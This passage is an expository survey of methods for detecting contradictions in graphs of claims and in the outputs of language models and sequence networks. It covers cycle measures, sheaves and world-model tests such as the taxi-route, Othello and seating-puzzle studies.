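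A program can also learn how relations compose. Jwa and colleagues' program walks around the graph at random and, for each sequence of relations it follows, counts how often each relation directly links the two ends. It adds one to each count before converting the counts into probabilities, so that a relation it has never seen with that sequence does not get a probability of zero. It sets its alarm threshold using sets of facts known to be consistent, so it needs no examples of contradictions.

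The counts cover only relations that the graph stores. One of their benchmarks has parents but no grandparents, so the counts cannot flag Cleo as the mother of her own grandmother. For such cases they use TransE, an older method that learns vectors for entities and relations such that h + r ≈ t for every fact (h, r, t). If v is the vector for "parent of", the three claims require:

Ben ≈ Ana + v, Cleo ≈ Ben + v, Ana ≈ Cleo + v

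Adding these gives 3v ≈ 0, which is false unless v is itself close to zero.

### Orders and feedback arcs

For an order such as "earlier than", composition is the transitivity rule. Suppose each arrow points from the earlier event to the later one. If the claims are consistent, the events fit on a line with every arrow pointing forwards, so no path of arrows can return to its start. A cycle such as "A before B, B before C, C before A" is therefore a contradiction. Claims without a cycle are always consistent, because some event has no arrow coming in and can go first on the line. The remaining events also have no cycle, so we can choose the next event in the same way until all of them are placed.

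Tarjan's algorithm can check a graph for cycles in time proportional to the graph's size. It divides the nodes into strongly connected components, groups in which every node can reach every other by following arrows. An arrow lies on a cycle exactly when both its ends are in the same component.

It is much harder to measure how inconsistent an order graph is. A natural measure is the smallest number of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle, called the minimum feedback arc set. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that deciding whether k removals are enough is NP-complete. His proof starts from vertex cover, the hard problem of finding the fewest nodes in a network that touch every link. It replaces each node u with an internal arrow from u-in to u-out, and each link between u and v with two arrows, one from u-out to v-in and one from v-out to u-in. Each link then produces a cycle through the internal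 arrows of both its nodes. Removing v's internal arrow is at least as good as removing any arrow into v-in, because every cycle that enters v-in must continue through the internal arrow. The fewest removals that break every cycle therefore correspond to a smallest vertex cover, so a fast algorithm for minimum feedback arc set would also solve vertex cover quickly.

### Cycles in the answers of twelve language models

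Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, used this measure on 12 language models. They asked which of two artworks came out first, which of two historical figures was born first, and where one US city or state lies relative to another. Most sets had 20 objects, and the set of states had 51. They asked about each pair in both orders, so a set of 20 objects required 20 × 19 = 380 questions. For places, the model chose between north-east, north-west, south-east and south-west, and each answer added one arrow to an east–west graph and one to a north–south graph.

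To calculate the inconsistency score, their program arranges the objects in a line, mainly by how many arrows point to each one, and counts the arrows that point backwards. It divides this count by the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, which is 190 for 20 objects. The model gives two answers for each pair, so the score is twice the share of answers that point backwards. GPT-4o's score of 4.2 percent on artworks means that 8 of its 380 answers pointed backwards. A model that always answered "before" would score 100 percent, because each pair would have one arrow in each direction.

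The score is only an upper bound, because a better order might reverse fewer arrows. Lin and colleagues approximate because the exact problem is NP-complete, but 20 objects are few enough to solve exactly. A program could build the best order one object at a time, storing the smallest number of reversed arrows for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets of objects.

The table gives the scores in percent, except in the last column, which gives the share of wrong answers about a family tree. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for east–west and the second for north–south.

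| Model | Artworks | Older figures | Recent figures | Cities | States | Family tree (errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 13.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 1.9 | 13.7 |
| o1-mini | 21.9 | 36.8 | 14.5 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 2.3 / 2.7 | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 14.7 | 14.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4 | 18.5 | 4.2 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 | 0.4 / 0.9 | 9.8 |
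| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (16B) | 56.4 | 83.7 | 64.4 | 82.4 / 59.4 | 89.7 / 68.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 82.2 / 25.5 | 88.2 / 24.0 | 68.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.8 | 55.8 | 32.1 | 37.7 / 23.2 | 35.4 / 28.7 | 33.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.7 | 61.1 | 49.6 | 62.6 / 43.5 | 58.4 / 35.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.2 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 83.9 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 20.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.0 | 67.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 68.6 / 70.6 | 13.7 |
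| Qwen3-235B | 21.2 | 57.1 | 63.0 | 74.8 / 75.1 | 79.5 / 79.0 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o's answers about cities contained no contradictions, but no model was consistent on every task. All 12 models came out between April 2024 and April 2025, and several generations have followed, so the figures should not be used to describe current models.

The score also counts two kinds of conflict in the same way. One is a direct contradiction between two answers, such as when a model places A before B but, when the question is reversed, places B before A. The other is a contradiction around a longer cycle, which comparing two answers at a time would not reveal.

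Lin and colleagues examined some of the answers and found several causes. Sometimes a model gave different dates for the same event on different occasions, which is the clearest sign of a conflict in the model's knowledge. Other errors came from the reasoning. Some models were biased towards one answer, such as "before", or worked out where B lies relative to A and then reported this as the position of A relative to B. Many made mistakes with negative longitudes, such as −82 and −91 degrees, which helps to explain why Llama-3-8B did so much worse on east–west questions than on north–south ones.

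In two further tasks the prompt supplied the facts, so Lin and colleagues could check the answers for errors. The first task used a fictional map of 20 places. GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt listed coordinates. When the prompt gave each position relative to one central place, it got 4.7 percent of east–west and 3.7 percent of north–south relations wrong. When the prompt gave only the offset from each place to the next, the error rates rose to 73 and 72 percent. Comparing two places takes at most two offsets in the second version but up to 19 in the third. DeepSeek-R1 made no errors in the first two versions and got about 26 percent wrong in the third, while o4-mini made almost no errors in any version. Qwen3-235B got 63 and 73 percent wrong even when the prompt listed coordinates. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50 percent, so reversed or misread answers seem a more likely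 explanation than a lack of information about the map.

The second task was the family tree. The prompt gave ten relations among 11 people, with exactly one path between any two people, so comparing paths could not reveal a contradiction among the given facts. Each further relation that the model inferred created a second path between two people. Most errors involved in-laws or a person's sex. For example, DeepSeek-R1 made the same person the great-grandfather of one relative and the grandmother of another. This contradiction can be detected without a cycle because the two relations give the person different sexes.

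Lin and colleagues also gave models contradictory offsets between places, with as many offsets as places so that the chain closed into a loop. The models could either infer a relation or report that the information was inconsistent. o4-mini reported the inconsistency in 99 percent of cases, o1-mini in 91 percent, DeepSeek-R1 in 58 percent and GPT-4o in 15 percent. GPT-4o's low score on US cities evidently did not come from a general ability to notice contradictions.

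One way to repair inconsistent answers is to reverse the backward arrows. Another is to give each object i a position xᵢ on a line, add a penalty of max(0, 1 + xᵢ − xⱼ) for each claim that i comes before j, and adjust the positions to lower the total penalty. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.98 but could still differ a good deal. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite on recent figures, the first method gave 64 percent and the second 112 percent. Scores above 100 percent are possible because both answers about a pair can point backwards.

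The second method almost recovered the true order of the states after Lin and colleagues reversed a small share of the arrows at random. Real errors are often systematic, however, and a repair that follows the majority of answers would preserve a mistake that the model makes consistently. A map of the United States drawn from GPT-4o's repaired answers looked roughly right, while the one from Qwen2-7B was close to random. (Other researchers have reconstructed street maps from the routes a model produces.)

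Teaching the models the facts directly did not solve the problem either, since a model may know two dates and still fail to compare them reliably. After training on the dates and coordinates, Llama-3-8B knew 80 percent of the artwork dates, up by 65 points, but its inconsistency score for artworks fell by only 1.2 points. Qwen2-7B's knowledge of recent birth dates rose by 25 points, but its inconsistency on the same people also rose, by 12 points.

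### Three clocks in a ring

An order records only which of two things comes first. If claims also include amounts, every cycle provides an arithmetic test. Suppose an agent's memory holds three claims about clocks: B is one hour ahead of A, C is one hour ahead of B, and A is one hour ahead of C. Writing x for the reading of each clock,

x_B − x_A = 1, x_C − x_B = 1, x_A − x_C = 1

Any two of these claims can be true together. If A shows 0, B shows 1 and C shows 2, the first two hold and the third is off by 3. No readings satisfy all three, because the left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3. (The clocks here count hours without starting again. Twelve such clocks with ordinary twelve-hour dials could form a consistent ring.)

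*Topological Sheaves of Irreducibility* (Motta, Mambelli and Rozza, 2026) proves that no rule can decide whether the offsets in such a triangle are consistent without using all three. A rule that uses only the first two can't distinguish 1, 1 and −2, which are consistent, from 1, 1 and 1, which are not.

Conflicting measurements are often handled with least squares, which chooses the readings that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Whatever the readings, the errors on the three claims add up to three hours, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each error is one hour, which happens when all three clocks show the same time. The best fit is therefore off by one hour on every claim, even if two claims are true and the third is off by three. Dropping any one claim makes the other two consistent. Neither method identifies the false claim, because all three have the same role in the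 cycle.

A second cycle can help. Add a clock D that is one hour ahead of C and three hours ahead of A. There are now three cycles:

| Cycle | Sum of offsets | Includes "A is one hour ahead of C"? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | yes |
| A, D, C | 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 | yes |
| A, B, C, D | 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 | no |

If only one claim is false, the false one must be the claim that A is one hour ahead of C, because removing any other single claim leaves a contradiction. The least-squares error is now also largest on that claim, at 1.5 hours, but the method still assigns an error of 0.75 hours to each of the other claims, which would be true. Motta and colleagues warn that such errors need not be concentrated where the fault is, and that locating a fault requires an extra assumption, such as that few claims are false.

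### Sheaves

We can compare clocks by subtraction because they all use the same units. A sheaf is a mathematical structure for making comparisons when different parts of a graph may use different kinds of data. It assigns a space of possible data to each node and edge, and it gives each node a map to each of its edges that translates the node's data into the edge's terms. Two nodes agree on the edge between them if their translated data are the same. A global section is a choice of data for every node such that the nodes agree on every edge.

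*A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements. Preliminary Report and Discussion* (Zadrozny and Garbayo, 2018) applies this idea to conflicting medical guidelines. Each guideline is a node whose data are the recommendations compatible with it. If one guideline counts exercise per day and another per week, a map can multiply the daily amount by seven. Someone who exercises for 30 minutes every day also meets a minimum of 150 minutes per week, so a global section exists and the two guidelines merely disagree. If one guideline calls for mammograms every year and another calls for them every two years, there is no global section, and Zadrozny and Garbayo call this a contradiction.

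Every pair of sources can agree even when the sources cannot all be right. *Sheaves of Probability* (Biesel, 2024) gives an example with three agents, which we can adapt to the robot's parcel. Each agent has ruled out one room.

| | Mail room | Corridor | Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 40% | 60% | ruled out |
| Agent 2 | ruled out | 40% | 60% |
| Agent 3 | 60% | ruled out | 40% |

Under the rule Biesel examines, two agents agree if learning each other's evidence would leave them with the same probabilities. Agents 1 and 2 agree because both would become certain of the corridor, and the other pairs also agree. But together the three agents have ruled out every room. They also could not have started from the same probabilities, because those would have to form a cycle in which the corridor is likelier than the mail room, the lab likelier than the corridor, and the mail room likelier than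 the lab. Biesel proves that if every pair agrees and all the agents give a positive probability to at least one common possibility, then they could have started from the same probabilities, and those starting probabilities are unique.

### Ratings of consistency from a language model

Before a sheaf can be used on text, the sentences have to be turned into data that can be compared. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, proposed having a language model judge small groups of claims and using sheaves to combine the judgements. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 to rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, with 100 repetitions per pair. ChatGPT 4's ratings were mostly reasonable. ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes confused consistency with truth, giving a 0 to the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively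 demonstrated" and "the earth is flat" because science supports the first and rejects the second.

They also tried three claims that conflict only as a group: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. Every pair is consistent, so accurate ratings would all be 10, as they would for three unrelated claims. The ratings alone therefore could not distinguish the two cases. Unlike these ratings, offsets between clocks can be added along a path.

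The models sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat". Huntsman and colleagues conclude that the hidden inconsistency is detectable. But the pair is consistent on its own, and ChatGPT 4 explained one rating of 5 by referring to the colour of the earth's sky, which neither claim mentions. Adding outside facts may work for common knowledge, but a model with no access to the robot's memory could not supply a missing fact about door B.

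Huntsman and colleagues only outline the sheaf step. One version translates the claims into logical formulas and builds a sheaf whose global sections are the truth assignments that satisfy all of them. This version would detect the conflict about the sky because it keeps the content of the claims, but it has to solve the same satisfiability problem as a logical solver. They also suggest measuring the consistency radius, which is how far the local data are from agreeing. A large radius indicates a conflict that small adjustments cannot remove, whereas a small one may be due to noise.

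### The cohomology group H¹ and a memory system's contradiction detector

In *SuperLocalMemory V3*, Bhardwaj (2026) makes a stronger claim for sheaves, about an agent's written memory. Each node of the graph is a context, such as a project or conversation. Its data are an embedding, a vector that a neural network computes from the text stored in memory for that context. Edges join contexts that share memories. Bhardwaj claims that the first cohomology group, H¹, is nonzero exactly when the memory contains genuine contradictions.

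The definition of H¹ starts from the coboundary, written δ, which turns data at the nodes into differences on the edges. If f gives a vector to each context, Bhardwaj defines the difference on the edge from u to v as

(δf)(u, v) = ρ(f(u)) − f(v)

where ρ is the map that translates u's vector into v's terms. If δf is zero on every edge, the contexts agree. H¹ classifies the edge data that cannot arise in this way. Two sets of edge data belong to the same class if they differ by δf for some f, and a set has class zero if it equals δf for some f. (This description is complete for graphs that consist only of nodes and edges. If a structure also has filled triangles, the edge data must first satisfy a condition on each one.) H¹ is nonzero if at least one set of edge data has a class other than zero.

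The clock example uses the constant sheaf, in which every node and edge holds one number and every map leaves that number unchanged. Differences between clock readings add to zero around the triangle, and any three offsets that add to zero come from some set of readings. The class of the offsets is therefore their sum around the triangle, which is 3 for the contradictory claims. Motta and colleagues prove, in a more general setting, that such data fit some assignment exactly when their class is zero.

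H¹ itself, however, contains all the possible classes, so it does not depend on which one the agent's claims belong to. If the offsets change to 1, 1 and −2, the contradiction disappears but H¹ stays the same. For the constant sheaf on a connected graph with V nodes and E edges, H¹ has dimension E − V + 1, which is 1 for the triangle of clocks, 2 once clock D is added, and 0 for any tree. This dimension is the number of independent cycles, and therefore the number of independent consistency tests that the claims allow, whether or not the claims pass them.

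Bhardwaj's claim is wrong because H¹ can be nonzero when contexts agree and zero when they conflict. If three contexts form a triangle, all store the same vector, and all maps leave vectors unchanged, the contexts agree perfectly but H¹ is nonzero. In Bhardwaj's example of a conflict, one memory states that an API (a programming interface) uses REST and another that it uses GraphQL, a different design. If these two contexts are joined by one edge, H¹ is zero, because any difference on the edge can come from some choice of vectors at its ends. More generally, if data f are stored at the nodes, the differences on the edges are δf by definition, so their class in H¹ is always zero, however badly the contexts conflict.

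Changing the maps changes H¹ but does not fix the argument, because H¹ still depends only on the graph and its maps, not on the stored data. Motta and colleagues take the triangle with the constant sheaf and make one of the maps multiply by a fixed number λ other than 0 or 1. H¹ becomes zero, and every set of offsets has exactly one solution. In another of their examples, the graph has only one edge, but H¹ is nonzero because the edge holds a number that neither of its ends can supply.

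What does measure a conflict depends on where the data are. For vectors stored at the nodes, it is the size of δf. For claims about differences, such as the offsets between clocks, it is the class of those claims. The detector that Bhardwaj describes for practical use in fact relies on the first of these and does not need H¹. It computes

κ = ‖δf‖² ÷ (‖f‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If κ exceeds 0.45, the system marks the newer memory as superseding the older one, which is the wrong choice in a case like the clerk's note.

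Whether κ detects contradictions depends on what the vectors represent. If two contexts hold vectors of length 1 and the map leaves them unchanged, κ is almost exactly 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors. The detector then raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.55, that is, when the two texts are sufficiently dissimilar. But contradictory sentences often have very similar embeddings, because they share a topic and most of their words. The detector might well miss the contradiction between "Door B is open" and "door B is not open", yet raise an alarm for two compatible notes about different features of the door. Better maps could reduce this problem, but they would have to distinguish contradictions from ordinary differences in content. Another difficulty, in the API example, is that two projects may simply use different APIs.

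Bhardwaj tests the detector only indirectly, by switching it off and measuring how well the system answers questions about one long conversation. Accuracy on 81 questions fell from 60.4 to 58.7 percent, a difference of little more than one question and well within the margin of error. A comparison over six conversations showed a larger benefit, but Bhardwaj switched off two other components along with the detector. Bhardwaj attributes the small effect to the benchmark, which contains few genuine contradictions. For the same reason, the test cannot show how many contradictions the detector would catch or how often it would flag compatible memories.

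## Testing whether different histories lead to the same state

An agent that only chooses actions can still contradict itself. If a robot can reach the lab by two routes, the same actions are possible there whichever route it took. An agent that treats unloading a parcel as possible after one route but impossible after the other is contradicting itself about the lab. Conversely, if two histories end in different situations, at least some of the agent's predictions after them should differ. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned these two requirements into a test for networks that predict sequences.

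### Finite automata and the Myhill-Nerode theorem

A deterministic finite automaton describes a world with finitely many states, where each action has exactly one result in each state. Suppose the delivery robot moves between only two rooms, the mail room and the lab, and starts in the mail room. Its two commands are "cross", which takes it to the other room, and "unload", which works only in the lab.

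| State | After "cross" | After "unload" |
|---|---|---|
| Mail room | lab | not allowed |
| Lab | mail room | lab |

The histories "cross" and "cross, cross, cross" both end in the lab, and any continuation that is valid after one is valid after the other. Two histories are equivalent if this holds for every possible continuation. Here all histories fall into three classes: those that end in the mail room, those that end in the lab, and those that already contain a forbidden command. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s that a set of sequences has finitely many such classes exactly when a finite automaton can recognise it, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. (The third class corresponds to a "reject" state, which the table leaves out.)

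The theorem defines a state without referring to anything inside the agent, so a researcher can test for states using only a network's predictions. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the definition with strings of 0s and 1s in which all that matters is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The robot's room likewise depends only on whether it has crossed an odd or even number of times.

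For any two different states of the smallest automaton, some continuation is valid from one and not from the other. Such a continuation is minimal if both states allow every step before the last. Vafa and colleagues call the set of minimal continuations the Myhill-Nerode boundary. The boundary between the lab and the mail room contains "unload", "cross, cross, unload", and every other sequence with an even number of crossings followed by "unload". Continuations that both states allow, such as "cross, cross", form the interior.

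### A model that ignores the board

In the two-room world, one command is enough to tell the states apart, but in larger worlds the difference may appear only many steps later. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is valid if its column has room. The state is the number of discs in each column.

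If each column can hold 1,000 discs and all combinations of heights are equally likely, at least one column is full in only about 0.7 percent of states. A model that ignores the board and gives every column a probability of 1/7 therefore picks a valid move in over 99 percent of states. Two boards with plenty of room in every column allow the same moves for a long time, so a test of the next move cannot distinguish them.

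Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it identifies exactly the right set of possible next moves after every history. The Connect-4 example shows that a model can come very close to this standard and still be far from recovering the automaton.

### Compression and distinction

Networks give almost every token some probability, so a researcher first has to decide which continuations a network accepts. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its steps has a probability above a threshold ε, which they set to 0.01 in their main tests. The network's own boundary between histories s₁ and s₂ is then the set of minimal continuations that it accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.

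The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so the network's boundary should be empty too. A pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 if even one continuation separates the histories. The compression precision is the average score across pairs.

The distinction test uses histories that end in different states, q₁ and q₂, and has two scores:

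- **Distinction recall** is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂.
- **Distinction precision** is the share of the network's boundary that is really valid from q₁ but not from q₂.

Suppose a test of the two-room robot covers continuations of up to three commands. A network correctly accepts "unload" in the lab and rejects it in the mail room, but it accepts "cross, cross, unload" in both. The network's boundary therefore contains only "unload", which is one of the two sequences in the true boundary. Its recall is 0.5 because it misses the other sequence, and its precision is 1 because "unload" is correct.

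A compression failure is a contradiction, because the network allows a continuation after one history and rules it out after another that leads to the same state. Low recall points to a gap, a difference between states that the network does not represent. Both tests are needed. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board treats all histories alike, so it has perfect compression precision but zero recall.

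### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of Manhattan taxi rides in early 2014. They matched each pickup and drop-off to a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and labelled each street with one of eight compass directions. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination, the turns and an end marker. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are 4,580² (about 21 million) states, plus one for the end of the ride.

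They made three datasets. The first contains the shortest route for each ride. The second contains the shortest routes after randomly lengthening each street to imitate traffic. The third contains random walks of up to 100 steps. They then trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, to predict the next token.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
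|---|---|---|---|
| Training sequences | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Network parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Valid next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Current intersection found by a probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

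These networks did very well on the usual measures. Their routes between unseen pairs of intersections were valid 96 to 99 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the routes from the shortest-paths network were the shortest possible.

The compression test was much harder. Vafa and colleagues picked a state at random and walked backwards from it twice to get two histories of equal length. They sampled 30 continuations after one history and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for half of the states tested for compression, it accepted a continuation after one history and rejected it after the other. When they limited the continuations to a single turn, its compression precision was 100 percent, so a next-turn test would have missed all of these contradictions.

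The low recall of the other two networks is harder to interpret. A network trained only on efficient routes can reasonably give a legal but roundabout turn a probability below 0.01, and the metric then counts that turn as rejected. Low recall may therefore mean that the network has not learned that the street exists, or only that it gives a low probability to a taxi using that street.

### Rebuilding the map from the routes

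To illustrate the contradictions, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. They generated routes for 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program keeps every intersection in its real position and adds the real street whenever a turn is legal. When a network makes an illegal turn, the program adds a false street in the stated direction. It connects this street to the intersection within half a mile that allows the largest number of the following turns. An intersection may have at most four outgoing streets, as in the real city, and no two may go in the same direction.

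The map for the random-walk network looks little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled north-west run east, and many could exist only as flyovers above other streets. Even with these streets added, the program could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. Loosening the limits on the number and length of streets did not produce a coherent map either.

Vafa and colleagues used a noise-matched control to test whether the network had a correct map and only made occasional slips in writing out the turns. They took valid routes and changed a turn at random in 20 percent of them, matching the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The map rebuilt from these corrupted routes was much closer to the real one than the map rebuilt from the network's routes, so isolated random slips do not explain the network's errors.

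However, the control does not rule out errors with a common cause. A network could have a correct map but lose track of its position on it. Its next few turns would then fit some other intersection, and the program would have to add nonexistent streets to account for them.

### Detours

A faulty world model matters more when something unexpected happens. In the detour test, the network drives towards a destination, but at each step there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its turn with another legal one. The replacement is random or, in the adversarial version, the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A route to the destination always remains. The table gives the percentage of routes that were valid.

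| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random detours | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random detours | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks, random detours | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks, adversarial detours | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

These results help interpret the low recall of the two networks trained on efficient routes. If they had represented all the streets and only assigned some turns low probability, they should have been able to continue legally after a detour. But detours at one step in a hundred made about a third of the shortest-paths network's routes invalid. The random-walk network failed only when detours were frequent.

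### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also applied the metrics to two Othello networks that other researchers had trained, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Two openings that produce the same board should allow the same continuations. The championship network had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27, while the synthetic one scored 0.98 and 1.00. The synthetic network also handled detours better. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10 percent of moves with random ones, the championship network completed 5 percent of its games legally and the synthetic one 97 percent. The synthetic network's results show that a trained network can pass these tests.

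The tests for language models used puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. Statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements still possible, and a further statement is valid if it leaves at least one. For the compression test, a model received two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements, and judged whether five further statements were valid after each set. It failed if any judgment differed between the two sets. "Solved" in the table is the model's accuracy on puzzles whose statements fix everybody's seat.

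| Model | Solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

According to the paper's text, every model has a compression precision of 40 percent or less, but its table lists 53 percent for Qwen 1.5 110B. The table is more reliable because it reports each model's score with a standard error. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores do not describe current models.

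The scores also make the models' errors look more frequent than they were. If a model always works out the correct arrangements but misjudges one statement in ten at random, its two answers about a statement match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and all five pairs match with probability 0.82⁵, or about 0.37. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's score of 0.21, a failure on about four states out of five, corresponds to misjudging about 16 percent of statements. That is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements.

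### Training networks to be more consistent

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) later used the taxi data to test whether a different training method would help. Ordinary training rewards a transformer only for predicting the next token, and the transformer can look back at the whole history each time, so it doesn't have to summarise histories that lead to the same state in the same way. They added a small network that predicts the transformer's next latent state from its current one and the next token. They prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, the latent state must contain everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

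They trained on the random walks for six passes through the data, whereas Vafa and colleagues used one. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised compression precision from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under frequent random detours from 85 to 95 percent. Training the network to predict several future tokens made it equally robust to detours but did not improve compression precision, which was 0.64.

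The improvement in compression may be smaller than this. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) tested the released networks with the original benchmark code and measured compression at 0.52 for ordinary training and 0.56 for the new method. With adversarial detours at 75 percent of steps, the ordinarily trained network succeeded on 77.5 percent of rides and the network trained with the new method succeeded on 78.5 percent.

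In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the harder shortest-paths data to train a network to predict up to eight tokens ahead. They also trained its internal predictions to be closer to the latent states it computes after seeing the intervening turns. Compression precision rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and success with detours at 1 percent of steps rose from 69 to 73 percent, but distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

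Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that training a model to predict further ahead makes it represent histories that share a future more similarly, even if their present states differ. In a tiny linear model with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E, training on two steps at once also strengthened a move from A to D that never appeared in the data. A method that removes contradictions by merging histories can therefore obscure real differences between states. Zhong and colleagues reduced this effect with a four-token version, which scored 0.135 on compression and 0.327 on distinction precision.

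### The choice of threshold

All these scores depend on the threshold ε. If the network gives a turn a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after another, the test counts a contradiction at ε = 0.01, although the two predictions are almost identical. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on the random-walk network with other values of ε, using a smaller sample.

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
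|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At the lowest threshold the network accepts nearly everything and resembles the Connect-4 model that ignores the board. The network looks much better at a threshold of 0.0001 than at the usual 0.01, so the often-quoted figure of one half depends partly on the choice of threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, which is true in that no row is perfect. The shortest-paths network does badly at all four thresholds, with a recall of at most 0.29.

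Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by checking only the move a network chooses. They call a network sound if its choice is legal after every valid history. To disprove soundness, an adversary plays legal chess moves as white and tries to lead the network into an illegal reply. The method requires the rules of chess but no list of states, so it also works for worlds that no finite automaton can describe.

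None of their 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves in at least 99.75 percent of ordinary test positions. The strongest adversary looks one move ahead and picks the legal move that gives some illegal reply the highest probability. Against a network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97 percent of games. An adversary that copied the detour test, by playing the move the network considered least likely, succeeded in 52 percent, fewer than the 67 percent for random legal moves. A network that survives adversarial detours may therefore still have serious faults that a better search would find. (The detour adversary did much better, at 94 percent, when the network sampled from its four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one.)

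Starting from familiar openings made networks trained on human games look sounder than they were. The strongest adversary beat one of them in just under 40 percent of games that began with openings from the training data, but in 86 percent of games that began with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such networks tend to steer play back towards familiar positions. Their test only detects illegal moves that a network allows, so a network can be sound and still treat many legal moves as impossible.

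### Unknown worlds and chance

The metrics of Vafa and colleagues require a true model that is known, finite and deterministic. Without such a model, nobody can list the valid continuations or calculate the true boundary. Few agents outside games and puzzles work in a world that meets these conditions. The delivery robot's commands do not determine its state if a caretaker can close a door or a command can fail by chance.

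The compression test requires less knowledge of the environment than the distinction test, because a researcher only has to know that two histories end in the same state, not which continuations are valid there. For example, a researcher who knows that two crossings bring the robot back to the mail room can compare its predictions before and after the crossings, even without a full plan of the building.

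When outcomes depend partly on chance, sorting continuations into valid and invalid is too coarse, because almost any continuation may be possible. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) extends the theorem by comparing probabilities. It treats two histories as equivalent if, up to a fixed horizon, every controller with limited memory would face the same probabilities of future observations after either history. A test based on this definition would have to estimate those probabilities for both the real world and the agent.

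A network that is consistently wrong can also get a high compression score. Beckmann and colleagues followed a network through training and found that after 200 updates it scored 0.404, close to a fully trained network's score, although only 1.8 percent of its rides stayed on the streets. It had learned to accept the same wrong continuations after two histories that led to the same state.

### Contradictory routes from a faithful map

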